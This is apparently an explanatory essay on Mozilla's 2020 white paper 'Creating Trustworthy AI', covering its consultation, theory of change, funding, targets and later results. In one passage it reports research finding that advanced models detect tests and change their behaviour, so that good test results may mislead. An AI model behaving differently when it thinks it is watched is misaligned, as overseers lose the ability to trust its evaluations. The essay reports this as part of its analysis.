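# Mozilla's 2020 White Paper "Creating Trustworthy AI" and Its Theory of Change

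## How the paper was written and what commenters changed

Becca Ricks and Mark Surman wrote *Creating Trustworthy AI*, a white paper on artificial intelligence in consumer technology, for the Mozilla Foundation. The Foundation published it on 15 December 2020. The paper describes seven kinds of harm and proposes four areas, or levers, for change: industry norms, new technology and products, consumer demand, and regulation and incentives. At the release, Mozilla called it "more like an action plan" than a traditional piece of research. The Foundation planned to use it as a blueprint for its research, advocacy and grantmaking.

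Mozilla began in 1998 as an open-source software project, whose code anyone may read, use and change. By the time of the paper, its two main bodies were the Mozilla Foundation, an American charity, and the company it owns, the Mozilla Corporation, which makes the Firefox web browser. Mozilla gave the Corporation its market-based work and the Foundation its "movement building", which meant funding, connecting and campaigning with outside people and organisations. By 2020 the Foundation was spending more than $20 million a year on movement building. The white paper came from the Foundation, and most of its recommendations depend on companies, investors and legislators whom Mozilla could only try to persuade.

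The paper centres on a theory of change, a map of the steps by which an organisation expects its work to lead to a stated goal. According to *Foundation/AI*, a page on Mozilla's public wiki, this one was meant to define the changes in the world that Mozilla and its allies would pursue, the strategies they might use, and the results for which Mozilla would hold itself accountable.

Mozilla took the term "trustworthy AI" from the European Union's High-Level Expert Group on AI, which advised the European Commission. Others had used "ethical", "responsible" and "healthy" for much the same idea, but Mozilla found "trustworthy" the most useful. The README that opens the final paper defines it as AI that is "demonstrably worthy of trust", technology that considers accountability, agency, and individual and collective well-being. Agency means people keep control over the technology they use. Accountability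 means companies answer for AI that discriminates, abuses data or makes people unsafe.

The other two basic terms are broad. "AI" covers everything from simple algorithms and automation to complex machine learning, in which software learns patterns from data, as well as the people who maintain such systems. Consumer technology means "general purpose internet products and services aimed at a wide audience". The README's examples include social media, search engines, ride-sharing apps, smart home devices, online shops, and platforms that use algorithms to decide on loans or job applications.

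### From a broad strategy to one goal

The Foundation had been trying to build a movement for a "healthier internet" since January 2016, and two years later it added a first, rough theory of change. In September 2018 an evaluation of the programmes found this theory too broad. Staff needed specific, measurable direction, so the Foundation decided to add a single "impact goal". It drew up a short list of four, recommended "better machine decision making" to its board of directors, and announced the choice in November 2018 along with an issue brief to use in consulting allies.

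By March 2019 Mozilla had changed the name of its goal from "better decision making" to "trustworthy AI", which shifted the emphasis from how well a machine performs to who controls it and who answers for it. In April Surman, the Foundation's executive director, narrowed the field to consumer technology, where he thought Mozilla could have the biggest impact. In May he set out four aspects the work might focus on: accountability, agency, rights and open source. By August Mozilla had settled on agency and accountability as its long-term outcomes, and open source, the practice on which Mozilla had grown up, was no longer a heading. Mozilla had also written an overarching goal: "in a world of AI, consumer technology enriches the lives of human beings".

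When the draft came out, Surman explained the pairing of agency and accountability in a post. In it, Mozilla treats agency as proactive, because designers have to build it into a product from the start, and accountability as reactive, because it covers ways to respond when things go wrong. Surman called the two mutually reinforcing. A setting that lets people turn off personalised recommendations would belong under agency, and a regulator's power to fine the company that runs them would belong under accountability.

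The Foundation reviewed the literature and consulted scores of specialists from industry, civil society, universities and the public sector. It also drew on its own campaigns, which had pressed YouTube over recommendations that spread misinformation and called on Facebook to open up data on political advertising, and on the art projects and fellowships about AI's effects on society that it had funded with about $4 million. Mozilla published the draft, version 0.9, in May 2020, after what it counted as 18 months of conversations, research and experiment.

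### The request for comment

Mozilla published the draft as a "request for comment", a name borrowed from the open process internet engineers had used for decades to develop technical standards, such as those for email. In the first of three stages Surman planned, partners, friends and critics would comment on the text from May to September 2020. Mozilla preferred blog posts or other public documents, which would also reach a wider audience, but it offered an online form and town-hall meetings for anyone who wanted something quicker. It asked in particular for examples from outside Europe and North America.

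The second stage was a mapping exercise, planned to run until November. Mozilla's research team would record who was already working on trustworthy AI, from university courses and prototypes to consumer campaigns and government policies. It would also look more deeply at data stewardship, meaning new ways of holding and governing people's data. The Foundation hoped that 250 people and organisations would take part in the mapping and comment on the paper. In the third stage, which Surman called the most important, Mozilla would decide by the end of the year where to work more closely with others. The results would inform its plans for 2021 and version 1.0 of the paper. Mozilla was already considering data stewardship and support for African entrepreneurs, researchers and activists who wanted an AI industry independent of American and Chinese companies.

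The final text met the deadline. Mozilla evidently liked the format, because Surman, Bdeir and colleagues again used the label "version 0.9" and asked for public input when they published *Accelerating Progress Toward Trustworthy AI*, a later status update on the 2020 paper.

Nearly two months into the first stage, Mozilla (2020) published an interim summary of what it had heard and thanked those who had contributed so far. The list includes nine outside organisations, among them the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, the Panoptykon Foundation (a Polish digital rights group), the European Commission, the German development agency GIZ, the Aspen Institute and the Open Society Foundations. It also includes 18 current or former Mozilla fellows, whose work the Foundation had supported, and gives particular thanks to the Corporation's policy team and Firefox's machine-learning team. Some of the outside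 organisations also had ties to the Foundation. Mozilla had a fellow, Karolina Iwańska, embedded at Panoptykon, for example. The early commenters were thus largely people who already knew Mozilla and broadly shared its aims. That makes their sharper criticisms more telling, but the list includes none of the companies whose products the paper describes.

The December release post describes a wider group in vaguer terms, as contributors "from around the world" who included civil rights activists, machine-learning experts, policy makers, artists and professors. Every place it mentions is in Europe or North America. The Foundation did not say who made which criticism. The interim summary gives five points in Mozilla's own words and then a list of names, so it provides no basis for attributing any of the points to the Montreal institute, Panoptykon or anyone else listed.

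### The five criticisms and the final text

Some readers could not tell which products counted as consumer technology, because governments often buy or borrow consumer products. In the interim summary, Mozilla cited Amazon's Ring video doorbells, whose footage reached police departments, and governments that had turned to Google and Apple for help tracing the contacts of people with COVID-19. It suggested that the definition might be expanded to cover consumer products used by governments, police forces and their suppliers.

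In December Ricks and Surman extended the list of examples to lending and hiring platforms, where an automated decision can deny someone a loan or a job. They also added a passage on limitations that places government surveillance, police facial recognition and automated weapons outside Mozilla's usual focus, and they credit other organisations, such as the American Civil Liberties Union and Amnesty International, with working on those issues. They argue that technologies often become normal in consumer products before governments adopt them, so work on consumer products can influence public uses later. This argument is plausible for doorbell cameras but much weaker for systems that agencies commission for their own use and consumers never see.

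Commenters' most basic objection was that the draft, by balancing AI's opportunities against its risks, assumed that the technology could do what its makers claimed and that somebody should deploy it. They argued that some systems should not be built or used if they cannot meet a certain standard of fairness or explainability, and that some deep-learning models may be too complex ever to meet a high one. Mozilla accepted the point in the interim summary. *Creating Trustworthy AI*, in an abridged version issued after the May draft, tells readers not to assume that AI can do everything people claim, and to question whether such systems should be "researched, built, or deployed at all" in some circumstances. This is a real concession, but Mozilla names no system that should be refused and sets no test for refusal. In the limitations passage, it leaves to others the uses that most often prompt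 calls for a ban, police facial recognition and autonomous weapons.

The consultation coincided with the mid-2020 protests against racial injustice, and many commenters said that racial justice had to be more prominent in the paper. The draft already said that AI disproportionately harms marginalised communities, and several of its proposed outcomes dealt with the lack of diversity among the people who build AI. Commenters found this insufficient. They wanted Mozilla to support organisations such as Black in AI and Data for Black Lives, and to cite Black scholars of technology, including Timnit Gebru, Ruha Benjamin and Safiya Noble. In December Mozilla reported that the feedback had made racial justice "a more prominent lens" throughout the work. The final README, which sets the terms and limits of the argument, does not mention race.

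The other complaint was that the draft relied on Western examples. Its discussion of privacy, for instance, focused on places like the EU that already have data protection laws and the money to enforce them, which is of limited help to readers in countries with neither. In the final text, Ricks and Surman mostly acknowledge the problem rather than fix it. They write that many of their examples come from the EU and the United States, "especially in discussions of what effective regulatory regimes might look like", and invite readers to send others, but they still use Europe as their model for regulation.

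Commenters had offered one concrete alternative, pointing out that some Indigenous scholars had proposed ways of governing data that stress collective well-being, self-sovereignty, stewardship and justice. In the interim summary, Mozilla counted non-Western models of this sort among the most promising and promised to support them where possible. Mozilla did not mention them in its December account of the revisions, referring only to "more geographic, racial, and gender diversity viewpoints". Its examples of collective data governance in the abridged version were data trusts, which are independent bodies that hold people's data and owe them a duty of loyalty, and data cooperatives, which their members own and control.

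The technical criticisms had the clearest effect. Data scientists told Mozilla that the draft treated bias too much as a defect of datasets, when it also enters through the choices a team makes in designing and testing a model. They gave the example of a team that declares its model a success once it works 99.99% of the time. That team has chosen to accept that the model will fail 0.01% of the people it represents. On a service with four billion users, roughly the number of people Mozilla said were using consumer internet technology, that is 400,000 people. This calculation assumes that the test data resemble the real population and that errors fall on people evenly. If either assumption is wrong, a minority group may bear most of the failures without any change in the reported success rate.

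Machine-learning specialists also objected that the draft conflated transparency and explainability. They used "transparency" to mean openness about how a team made its technical decisions, or an accessible summary of what a model does. Explainability is the ability to show why a model made a particular prediction from a particular input. A lender could publish full documentation of its credit model and still be unable to tell an applicant why the model turned her down. Ricks and Surman added both the 99.99% example and this distinction to the final paper. These were also the easiest changes, since neither required Mozilla to alter its scope or priorities.

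Mozilla's definitions of AI and consumer technology changed less than it suggested in December, when it credited the feedback with helping to "hone" them. The definition of consumer technology gained new examples, but the sentence that defines AI is identical to the one on the Foundation's wiki page for the May draft. The definition of trustworthy AI changed most. In May Mozilla had named privacy, transparency and human well-being as the main considerations, and had added that with trustworthy AI "there is accountability for harms". The December version dropped privacy and transparency from the sentence, added agency, and changed human well-being to "individual and collective well-being".

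Dropping privacy from the definition was a smaller change than it looks, because the December wording restores an older scheme. An earlier Mozilla brief had already defined trustworthy AI by agency and accountability, and had listed privacy, transparency and well-being as parts of designing for agency. The word "collective" may have come partly from the commenters who raised Indigenous data governance, though Mozilla did not say so. The change to accountability matters more than the loss of privacy. In May, AI had to be accountable to count as trustworthy, but by December accountability was one of several things that the technology "considers", which is a much easier standard to meet.

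Mozilla reported no objections from commenters to the four levers, which did not change during the consultation. The levers predate the draft. The same early brief had set out four lines of work: helping developers build more trustworthy AI, generating interest and investment in the technology, building consumer demand, and encouraging governments to act.

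## The harms, the goal and the plan for reaching it

### Seven harms

The Mozilla Foundation's *Executive Summary* of the paper lists seven harms. The first, monopoly and centralisation, helps to cause several of the others. Only a handful of technology companies have the resources to build AI, and their lead tends to reinforce itself. A company with more data can usually train a better model and so make a better product, which attracts more users. Those users produce more data, which the company uses to train its next model.

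Suppose two video services have equally good engineers, but one has ten times as many viewers. Each time a viewer finishes a video, or gives up after a few seconds, the service gains a record that helps it decide what to recommend. The larger service collects about ten times as many records a day. Its advantage is greatest for obscure videos and unusual tastes, where its rival may have almost no records. As the larger service's recommendations improve, some viewers switch to it, and the gap in data widens. A newcomer will struggle to win users without the data, which it can only get from users. The cycle slows down, since each extra million records usually improves a model less than the previous million did. But the larger company also earns more, which it can spend on computing power.

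The same cycle gives companies a reason to collect and keep all the data they can, since they may not know which details will improve their next model. This leads to the harm that the Foundation calls data privacy and governance. Developers often build AI by gathering, storing and sharing personal data in invasive ways, and users have little say in what happens to it.

Bias enters through data, models and ways of framing a problem that reflect existing prejudice, and it harms marginalised communities most. If an employer has mostly hired men, a model trained on its past decisions will tend to rank men higher. Removing the applicant's sex from the data may not help, because the model can pick up the same pattern from hobbies or former schools. A lack of accountability and transparency makes the problem hard to correct. An applicant who does not know that a model rejected her, or why, has little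 evidence to take to a court or regulator.

Industry norms are on the list because companies build and release products quickly, without questioning the assumptions that go into them. For example, a team that trains a recommendation system to maximise viewing time assumes that time spent watching is a good measure of what viewers want, and may never check this on a tight schedule.

The Foundation treats the exploitation of workers and the environment as a single harm. AI needs vast amounts of computing power and human labour, most of it hidden from users. The people who maintain these systems are especially vulnerable to overwork, while the machines consume energy and speed up the extraction of natural resources. The last harm, safety and security, is the risk that "bad actors" will exploit AI systems to carry out more sophisticated attacks.

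In its release post, Mozilla counted "eight big challenges" instead of seven, most likely because of a formatting slip. The Mozilla Foundation's *Trustworthy AI White Paper* (2020), a library page with the same date as the release, has eight bullet points because the sentence about the climate is separated from the one about workers. The text is otherwise the same.

### From sixteen outcomes to one goal

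The goal, that consumer technology "enriches the lives of human beings", is older than Mozilla's work on AI. The Mozilla Foundation's *Introduction to the Theory of Change* acknowledges that it closely follows a line from the 2007 Mozilla Manifesto: "The internet must enrich the lives of individual human beings." In the theory of change, the two principles, agency and accountability, come directly below the goal. Below them are four medium-term outcomes, one for each lever, and each depends on four short-term outcomes. On its wiki, Mozilla gave the short-term outcomes a horizon of one to three years. The table condenses the wording in the Mozilla Foundation's *Mozilla's Theory of Change*. The GDPR, in 4.2, is the EU's main data protection law.

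| Lever and medium-term outcome | Short-term outcomes | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Industry norms:** builders increasingly use trustworthy AI guidelines and technologies | 1.1 Best practices emerge and change norms | 1.2 Employers seek staff with trustworthy AI training | 1.3 Diverse groups, including people shut out of tech, help design AI | 1.4 Investment in trustworthy AI and purchases of it rise |
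| **New technology and products:** early adopters embrace trustworthy products | 2.1 Developers get more basic technologies to build on | 2.2 More products include transparency as a feature | 2.3 Entrepreneurs and investors back other business models | 2.4 Artists and journalists help people imagine and criticise AI |
| **Consumer demand:** people choose trustworthy products, or demand them where none exist | 3.1 Products serve neglected people and markets | 3.2 Consumers can and do judge products on trustworthiness | 3.3 Citizens can and do hold companies to account | 3.4 More civil society groups promote trustworthy AI |
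| **Regulation and incentives:** new and existing laws make AI more trustworthy | 4.1 Governments gain the vision and skills to regulate | 4.2 Authorities enforce laws such as the GDPR more widely | 4.3 Regulators get the data and expertise to scrutinise AI | 4.4 Governments fund and reward trustworthy AI |

Under outcome 4.3, for example, a regulator with access to a company's data can find out whether its lending model discriminates. The regulator can then apply existing law (the medium-term outcome), and the company has to answer for the harm (accountability). Borrowers get fairer treatment, and consumer technology does a little more to enrich their lives. Each step is plausible, but any of them can fail. A regulator may have the data but lack the political support to use it, for instance. Mozilla did not specify how much progress at one level is needed to produce the next.

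The sixteen outcomes also cover the seven harms unevenly. Mozilla drew up the theory after a year of talks and pilot projects in 2019, which it said had reinforced four concerns in particular: monopoly, data governance, bias, and transparency with accountability. Industry norms later became both a harm and a means of change. "Creating Trustworthy AI" also identifies problems with the pay and conditions of AI workers, energy use, and attacks on AI systems, but it has no specific plan for them, and none of the outcomes mentions them.

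### The Microsoft precedent

Ricks and Surman argue that the plan needs progress on all four levers. Their example, which has a counterpart for each lever, is how Microsoft lost control of the web in the early 2000s. In their account, regulators stopped Microsoft from using Windows to create a monopoly for its browser, Internet Explorer. Open-source developers built Firefox, which revived web standards, the shared technical rules that let a site work in any browser. Web developers used those standards to make applications such as Gmail and Facebook, and consumers took up both the new browsers and the new applications.

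The role of regulators was more limited than this account suggests. The American government and a group of states sued Microsoft in 1998. In 2001 an appeals court agreed that the company had illegally protected its Windows monopoly, but overturned an order to break it up and a finding that it had tried to monopolise browsers. The case ended in a settlement that restricted Microsoft's conduct. When Firefox 1.0 came out in November 2004, Internet Explorer still had the great majority of users. The settlement may have deterred Microsoft from using Windows against later rivals, but it did not create a competitor. Microsoft also helped its challengers by neglecting Internet Explorer, releasing no major new version between 2001 and 2006. The theory of change does not include a complacent incumbent, and the large AI companies have not been complacent.

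Some of the precedent carries over to AI. Competition law still applies to dominant companies, developers can still agree on shared standards, and users can still organise. But the economics are much less favourable. Firefox's developers needed skill, time and the code that Netscape, an earlier browser company, had paid for and released. Once they had a working browser, another copy cost almost nothing, and users could switch in a few minutes and still visit the same websites. A company that wants to compete in AI needs data and computing power before it has a product, and more computing power for every user it serves.

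In a post on competition in AI, Mozilla summarised research by Max von Thun and Daniel Hanley of the Open Markets Institute, which found that a handful of companies control most of the computing power, data and cloud infrastructure needed for advanced AI. Open models can partly lower this barrier, because anyone who can download a trained model doesn't have to pay to train it. By 2024 developers could choose among open models such as Llama, Falcon and Mistral. But someone still had to pay to train them, and Meta, Facebook's parent company, paid to train Llama.

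Ricks and Surman proposed to address the scarcity of data with new ways of governing it. In the paper's conclusion, they predict that these could matter as much over the coming 25 years as open-source software had over the previous 25. If people pooled their data in trusts and cooperatives, small developers might gain access to material that only the largest companies could otherwise collect. Pooling would weaken the data cycle at the point where users' data become one company's property. It would not supply computing power, which none of the sixteen outcomes mentions. The new forms of data governance were also largely untried. In the Mozilla Foundation's *Mid Year Review in lieu of Annual Retreat* (2020), a set of slides for its board, staff reported a "major gap between theory and practice", with many people discussing data governance but few building anything.

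Gmail and Facebook, the paper's examples of what the open web made possible, belong to companies that went on to dominate it. Open standards and consumer choice broke one monopoly, then helped produce the concentration that is the first harm the paper lists. If the four levers worked the same way for AI, they could replace today's leading companies without making their successors more trustworthy.

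Surman and colleagues returned to the Microsoft story in 2024 and drew a narrower lesson from it. They found that AI had taken "a radical swing in the direction of closed technology", as leading companies stopped publishing their research and sold access to their models instead. Mozilla had dropped open source as a heading in 2019, but Surman and colleagues now called open source and broad market access key ingredients of agency and accountability.

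### Objections to the plan

Ricks and Surman leave most government and military uses of AI to other organisations, but their plan depends on governments as regulators and funders and, in the Executive Summary's version of outcome 4.4, as buyers. A welfare office that buys trustworthy AI will use it on people who apply for benefits, so the plan can't easily encourage governments to buy AI while leaving aside how they use it.

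"Creating Trustworthy AI" also defines safety and security narrowly. It considers the danger of people misusing AI systems, but not of a system acting against its developers' intentions, a problem researchers were already studying in 2020. Surman and colleagues partly addressed the omission in 2024, when they called themselves "AI realists", distinct from both unbridled optimists and people who fear that AI threatens humanity's existence. They gave priority to present-day harms such as bias and job loss, and argued that openness would reduce "both everyday and catastrophic risks". Openness lets outsiders look for faults, but a developer who discovers a dangerous one cannot recall the copies that people have already downloaded.

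Systems that behave unexpectedly also create a problem for Mozilla's definition of trustworthy AI as "demonstrably worthy of trust". In *Closing the AI Trust Gap*, Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026) point out that advanced models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them and adjust their behaviour. A good test result may therefore show only how a model behaves when it detects a test.

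Mozilla never said what would count as a demonstration. Papakonstantinou and colleagues argue that the market still has no agreed way to assess whether an AI system does more good than harm. They compare this to the economist George Akerlof's "market for lemons", in which buyers cannot tell good used cars from bad ones and so will not pay extra for a good one. Likewise, an AI company that spends heavily on safety gets little reward if its competitors can make the same claims. They also cite a 2026 survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners, in which 73% agreed that companies with stronger responsible-AI practices were likely to do better financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good.

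Ricks and Surman saw part of this problem. In their conclusion they warn against "trust washing", and they propose transparency (2.2) and regulators' access to data (4.3) to check companies' claims. Transparency may not be enough, because documenting a product's weaknesses gives useful material to competitors and to people who might sue, and a company can avoid this by disclosing little. Papakonstantinou and colleagues propose independent certification based on what happens when people use a system, which has no equivalent in the 2020 plan. Certification would supply the missing test, provided that the certifiers could agree on which results to measure.

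The outcomes have no thresholds either. Outcome 2.2 calls for transparency in "more" products, which a single additional product would satisfy. Ricks and Surman reply that nobody can chart a perfect course with so many variables, and they present the outcomes as signs of progress. They add that the theory describes work for many organisations besides Mozilla. Both points are reasonable, but together they make the theory very hard to prove wrong. Mozilla could count wider enforcement of the GDPR as progress even if it had not contributed, and could blame others if enforcement did not widen.

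### The money and the 2020 targets

When it released the paper, Mozilla cited spending of $20 million or more a year on its own work, but it spent less than that in 2020. In slides for its board, marked confidential but available on a third-party website, the Mozilla Foundation (2021) forecast total spending of $18.6 million for the year, against a budget of $23.3 million. About $6.1 million went to strategic operations, such as fundraising and finance, $8.1 million to fellowships, awards, research and the annual Mozilla Festival, and $4.4 million to advocacy. Much of the shortfall was due to the pandemic, which led the Foundation to cancel travel and events and delay some hiring.

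For 2020 the Foundation set objectives, each with a few measurable "key results". The draft had four, which correspond to outcomes 1.1, 2.1, 3.3 and 3.4. Two of these fall under consumer demand and none under regulation. In the final list, the Mozilla Foundation added an objective for its own organisation, which brought the number of key results to fifteen. The slides give these results for the twelve that concerned its programmes:

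| Outcome | Target for 2020 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | Publish the white paper | Published in December |
| 1.1 | 250 people and organisations join the mapping and comment on the paper | 147 |
| 1.1 | 25 collaborations on concrete projects | 35 |
| 2.1 | $3 million raised for data stewardship | About $6 million |
| 2.1 | 10 awards or fellowships | 11 |
| 2.1 | 4 networks working with Mozilla's new Data Futures Lab | 4 |
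| 3.3 | 3 million page views | 2.6 million |
| 3.3 | 75,000 new subscribers from sources aimed at people aged 18 to 35 | 75,044 |
| 3.3 | 25,000 people share evidence of how AI works | 22,000 |
| 3.4 | 30% more partners on joint work | 34% |
| 3.4 | 75% of partners report closer links between their issues and Mozilla's | 75% |
| 3.4 | 4 new partners in the Global South report closer links | 0 |

The Foundation met eight of these targets and missed four. The zero is due as much to missing data as to failure, because staff had not yet surveyed the relevant partners. The 34% is also uncertain, since 2020 was the first year the Foundation documented whom it worked with.

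Mozilla told the board that it had met 12 of its 15 targets. On a strict count it met nine, or ten if a first draft of a long-term funding model qualifies. The total reaches 12 only if the draft and the near misses on page views and shared evidence all count as successes. Staff had also planned to complete an audit of job descriptions but finished only 20% of it.

Some of the targets changed during the year, and the executive team approved edits in July, according to the Mozilla Foundation's *Foundation/Weekly Priorities/2020-07-13* (2020). The target for new subscribers became harder than in an earlier wording on the Foundation's wiki, which had called for 50,000. The page-view target became easier, though the Foundation still missed it. It had covered only content on trustworthy AI, but the new version covered all content as long as most of it dealt with that subject.

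Most of the targets measured Mozilla's activity and reach, so they do not make up for the missing thresholds. Outcome 3.3, for example, is about citizens who can hold companies accountable, but Mozilla could have met all three of its targets for that outcome even if no company had changed a product.

### The priorities for 2021

In February 2021, Mozilla's *Next steps on trustworthy AI* announced three priorities: transparency, bias and better data governance. Mozilla presented them to the Foundation's board as three-year plans, along with a fourth plan for alliances with other movements, such as those for racial justice. Each plan had its own short-term outcomes, and some now concerned regulation. The transparency plan included regulators' access to data (4.3), and the data governance plan included governments' capacity to regulate (4.1).

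Together, the four plans cover ten of the sixteen outcomes, leaving out 1.2, 1.4, 2.3, 3.1, 4.2 and 4.4. These six include all three outcomes that explicitly concern investment: money for trustworthy AI, investors' support for other business models, and government funding. The investment outcomes were harder for Mozilla to influence than its own grants and campaigns, but they bear directly on monopoly, the first harm on its list.

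The Foundation budgeted $29.2 million for 2021, over 50% more than its forecast spending for 2020. Most of its income came from the Mozilla Corporation, which pays it a royalty to use the Mozilla trademarks. The Foundation expected the royalty to provide $16.4 million of its $26.1 million income in 2020. Mozilla later reported that the Foundation's 2021 revenue was $30.2 million, including $20 million from the Corporation. The Corporation earned its money mainly from search engines that paid for a place in Firefox, chiefly Google, so Mozilla's campaign against concentrated power in AI depended heavily on money from one of the companies that held that power.

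The Mozilla Foundation also set numerical targets for its new objectives. It wanted 100 AI practitioners to endorse its best practices for transparency, and policymakers or people who influence them to cite its data or models 25 times. It planned to test seven data stewardship projects with real users and to have five jurisdictions use its advice on collective data rights. For bias, it aimed to increase investment in existing grantees by 50% and to involve 50,000 people in projects. Several of these targets came closer than those of 2020 to measuring an effect on others, although a citation may not lead to a law.

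The Foundation hoped that greater transparency would give people more agency, and that people wanted it, but wrote that "we don't know that this is true". It planned five pieces of research on what consumers expect from transparency and how they respond to it in practice.

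## Industry norms and new products: the plan and the results

Transparency, one of Mozilla's priorities for 2021, was already the most common principle in AI ethics guidelines. Ricks and Surman cite an analysis by Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena, who found transparency in 86.9% of 84 sets of guidelines and privacy in 56.0%. Despite this agreement, companies could still decide whether transparency required a summary of how a model works, an explanation of each decision or access to data for outside researchers.

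*Building New Tech and Products*, the chapter on the paper's second lever, cites the scholar Jenna Burrell, who traces the opacity of AI to corporate secrecy, the public's limited technical knowledge, and the complexity of machine learning. Techniques for explaining a model's predictions can help with complexity but not with corporate secrecy, so Mozilla wanted companies to build products that outsiders could audit. Its example was the public archives of political advertising that Facebook, Twitter and Google had created under pressure from campaigners and policymakers.

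### From principles to practice

The four outcomes for industry norms form a rough sequence. A principle such as fairness becomes a working practice (1.1) when, for example, a lender's engineers have to test a model on different groups of borrowers before they release it. Employers then need staff who can run such tests (1.2). People the industry has shut out join the design work (1.3) and notice failures the existing team would not have thought to look for. Investors and customers pay for the better products that result (1.4), which gives other companies a reason to copy them.

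The sequence can easily stall at the start, because a company can endorse a principle without changing how it works. *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2020 study of AI startups whose developers agreed that ethics was important in theory but did not consider it relevant to the early stages of development. It also cites research on software engineers who had ethical concerns but lacked the power to act on them. These concerns were typically about how customers would use a technology, and the engineers had little say in that, which better training would not have changed.

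### The Responsible Computer Science Challenge

Mozilla's largest effort to change norms through education began in October 2018, before the paper, when it launched the Responsible Computer Science Challenge with Omidyar Network, Schmidt Futures and Craig Newmark Philanthropies. The four funders wanted universities to teach ethics within ordinary computer science courses, so that students would not see it as a separate subject. According to Omidyar Network, they awarded $2.47 million to 17 projects at American institutions ranging from Harvard to Miami Dade College, with up to $150,000 for each project to develop and pilot its ideas. At Georgia Tech, students would act out the effects of a new technology on a community. The University of Maryland, Baltimore County planned "red teams" to look for ways students' own projects could cause harm.

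A second round of grants brought the total for these projects to $3.5 million by 2021, according to Mozilla's *Responsible Computing Challenge*. The programme then awarded up to $1.2 million to universities in Kenya and India, and Mozilla (2023) announced another $2,225,000 for 15 American institutions. The total is almost $7 million, not counting a South African cohort in 2025 and nine more American universities in 2026. In 2024, Surman and colleagues gave a lower figure, $2.7 million for 33 institutions, but seem to have counted only the cohorts since 2022.

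Mozilla says on its wiki that the programme has reached 64,211 students and 882 members of staff. The count is approximate at best, because Mozilla's figures for the first cohort vary. In an earlier review, Mozilla reported "more than 15,000 students" for all the projects together but 20,000 for the University of California, Berkeley alone. The wiki now lists 26,385 for the same cohort. These figures don't measure what the students learned.

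The best evidence on that comes from a study at Northeastern University, funded by a grant from the Challenge. In *The Effectiveness of Embedded Values Analysis Modules in Computer Science Education*, Kopec, Magnani and colleagues (2022) surveyed students before and after ethics modules that lasted one or two classes. In one module, students tried to design a fair hiring procedure in an online game, then discussed whether the process and its outcomes were fair. Kopec and colleagues obtained usable answers to both surveys from 189 students, about 44% of those enrolled.

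On a five-point scale, students' agreement that designing technology involves value judgements at many stages rose from 3.87 to 4.21. Their agreement that anything legal is morally permissible fell from 1.80 to 1.61. Two other attitudes moved in the intended direction by 0.07 and 0.08. But answers to a control question also rose by 0.08, and the modules could not have affected what it asked about, which was whether students had been sure of their choice of subject before they enrolled. The larger changes are more convincing, though the study had no comparison group, so something else in the courses could have contributed to them. Students also tended to agree that the modules had motivated them to deal with ethical problems in their careers. Kopec and colleagues did not follow them into work, and they write that only a long-term study could show whether the new attitudes last there. The modules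 did have a lasting effect on the university, which created two permanent teaching posts to run them.

Mozilla's review of the first cohort describes more mixed results from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County. Students could recognise that technology exposed people to different risks because of their race or gender, but they struggled to decide who was responsible and what to do about it. Over the longer term, they tended to remember and apply the ethical ideas closest to their own identity.

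A very good course would not by itself achieve outcome 1.2, which depends on employers. Surman and colleagues reported "incredible demand" for people with expertise in trustworthy AI, but gave no figures. But Abdalla and colleagues cite interviews at the University of Colorado Boulder, one of the Challenge's first grantees, which found that it was hard to get students to value ethics because they believed employers did not.

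Abdalla and colleagues surveyed 129 computer science students and recent graduates in Canada and the United States about what mattered to them in a job search. Of the six factors listed, pay ranked highest, with an average rank of 2.31, and ethical concerns ranked lowest, at 5.01. About 65% of respondents had applied to at least one of five large technology companies, and some said that the poor job market kept them from being selective. Nearly all came from universities that required some teaching in ethics. The sample was small and respondents may not have taken the Challenge's courses, so the survey cannot show whether the programme worked. It does suggest that graduates will not change the industry through their choice of employer unless more employers give them a reason to.

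Eight years after the Challenge began, researchers still knew little about whether it was achieving its ultimate aim. *Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses* (2026) describes the "deepest claim" of this kind of teaching, that it produces graduates who reason ethically about the systems they build, as untested for courses on the theory of computing.

### The 2024 review on norms

In February 2024 Surman and colleagues reviewed the whole plan in "Accelerating Progress Toward Trustworthy AI". They kept the four levers and described the progress and remaining work under each, with examples from Mozilla and elsewhere. The review shows what Mozilla thought it had achieved, but it is not an independent evaluation. Its sections on consumers and law cover the other two levers.

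On norms, Surman and colleagues found that large technology companies, and startups they backed, still dominated AI. Most of the progress Surman and colleagues reported was among critics and researchers. Timnit Gebru, whom commenters had urged Mozilla to cite in 2020, had founded an independent research institute after Google dismissed her. Two Mozilla fellows, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Abeba Birhane, had won recognition for their work on tools for auditing algorithms. Companies were regressing on outcome 1.3. Many had promised to hire and promote more people of colour after the racial justice protests of 2020, but Google and Meta were among those that cut spending on diversity in 2023.

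The fellowships show how difficult it is to separate Mozilla's influence from other people's. Raji and Birhane might have done much the same work with another funder. In an evaluation of its fellowships and awards, Mozilla acknowledged that it was hard to measure its contribution to a movement with so many participants.

Four years after the white paper, experts still disagreed about how to measure transparency, the principle that AI guidelines endorsed most often. Surman and colleagues discuss a Stanford University index that scored ten leading AI developers on transparency, and note that critics considered it biased towards closed models.

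### Building blocks for developers

The second lever was meant to give developers better technologies to build with. Under outcome 2.1, Mozilla hoped for technologies that would let them train AI without collecting everyone's data in one place. The main one was federated learning, which researchers at Google had developed. To improve its speech recognition, for example, a company sends the current model to its users' phones, and each phone adjusts the model using the recordings stored there. The phones send back only the adjustments, not the recordings, and the company combines them into a new model before starting another round. Someone who studied the adjustments might still be able to work out something about the recordings.

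Differential privacy limits this kind of leak by adding random noise to the calculation, so that the result should be almost the same whether or not any one person's data is included. Adding or removing one person's data can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most *e*<sup>ε</sup>, where ε is a number the developer chooses. If ε is 0.1, the factor is about 1.11. A smaller ε gives stronger privacy but requires more noise, which tends to make the model less accurate.

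These methods protect privacy but do little to reduce monopoly. A company with a billion phones in use gains far more from federated learning than a startup with a thousand. Mozilla recognised a similar problem with pre-trained models, which smaller companies often took from Google or IBM. Making the most popular models more trustworthy would improve many products quickly, but it could also strengthen the companies that supplied them.

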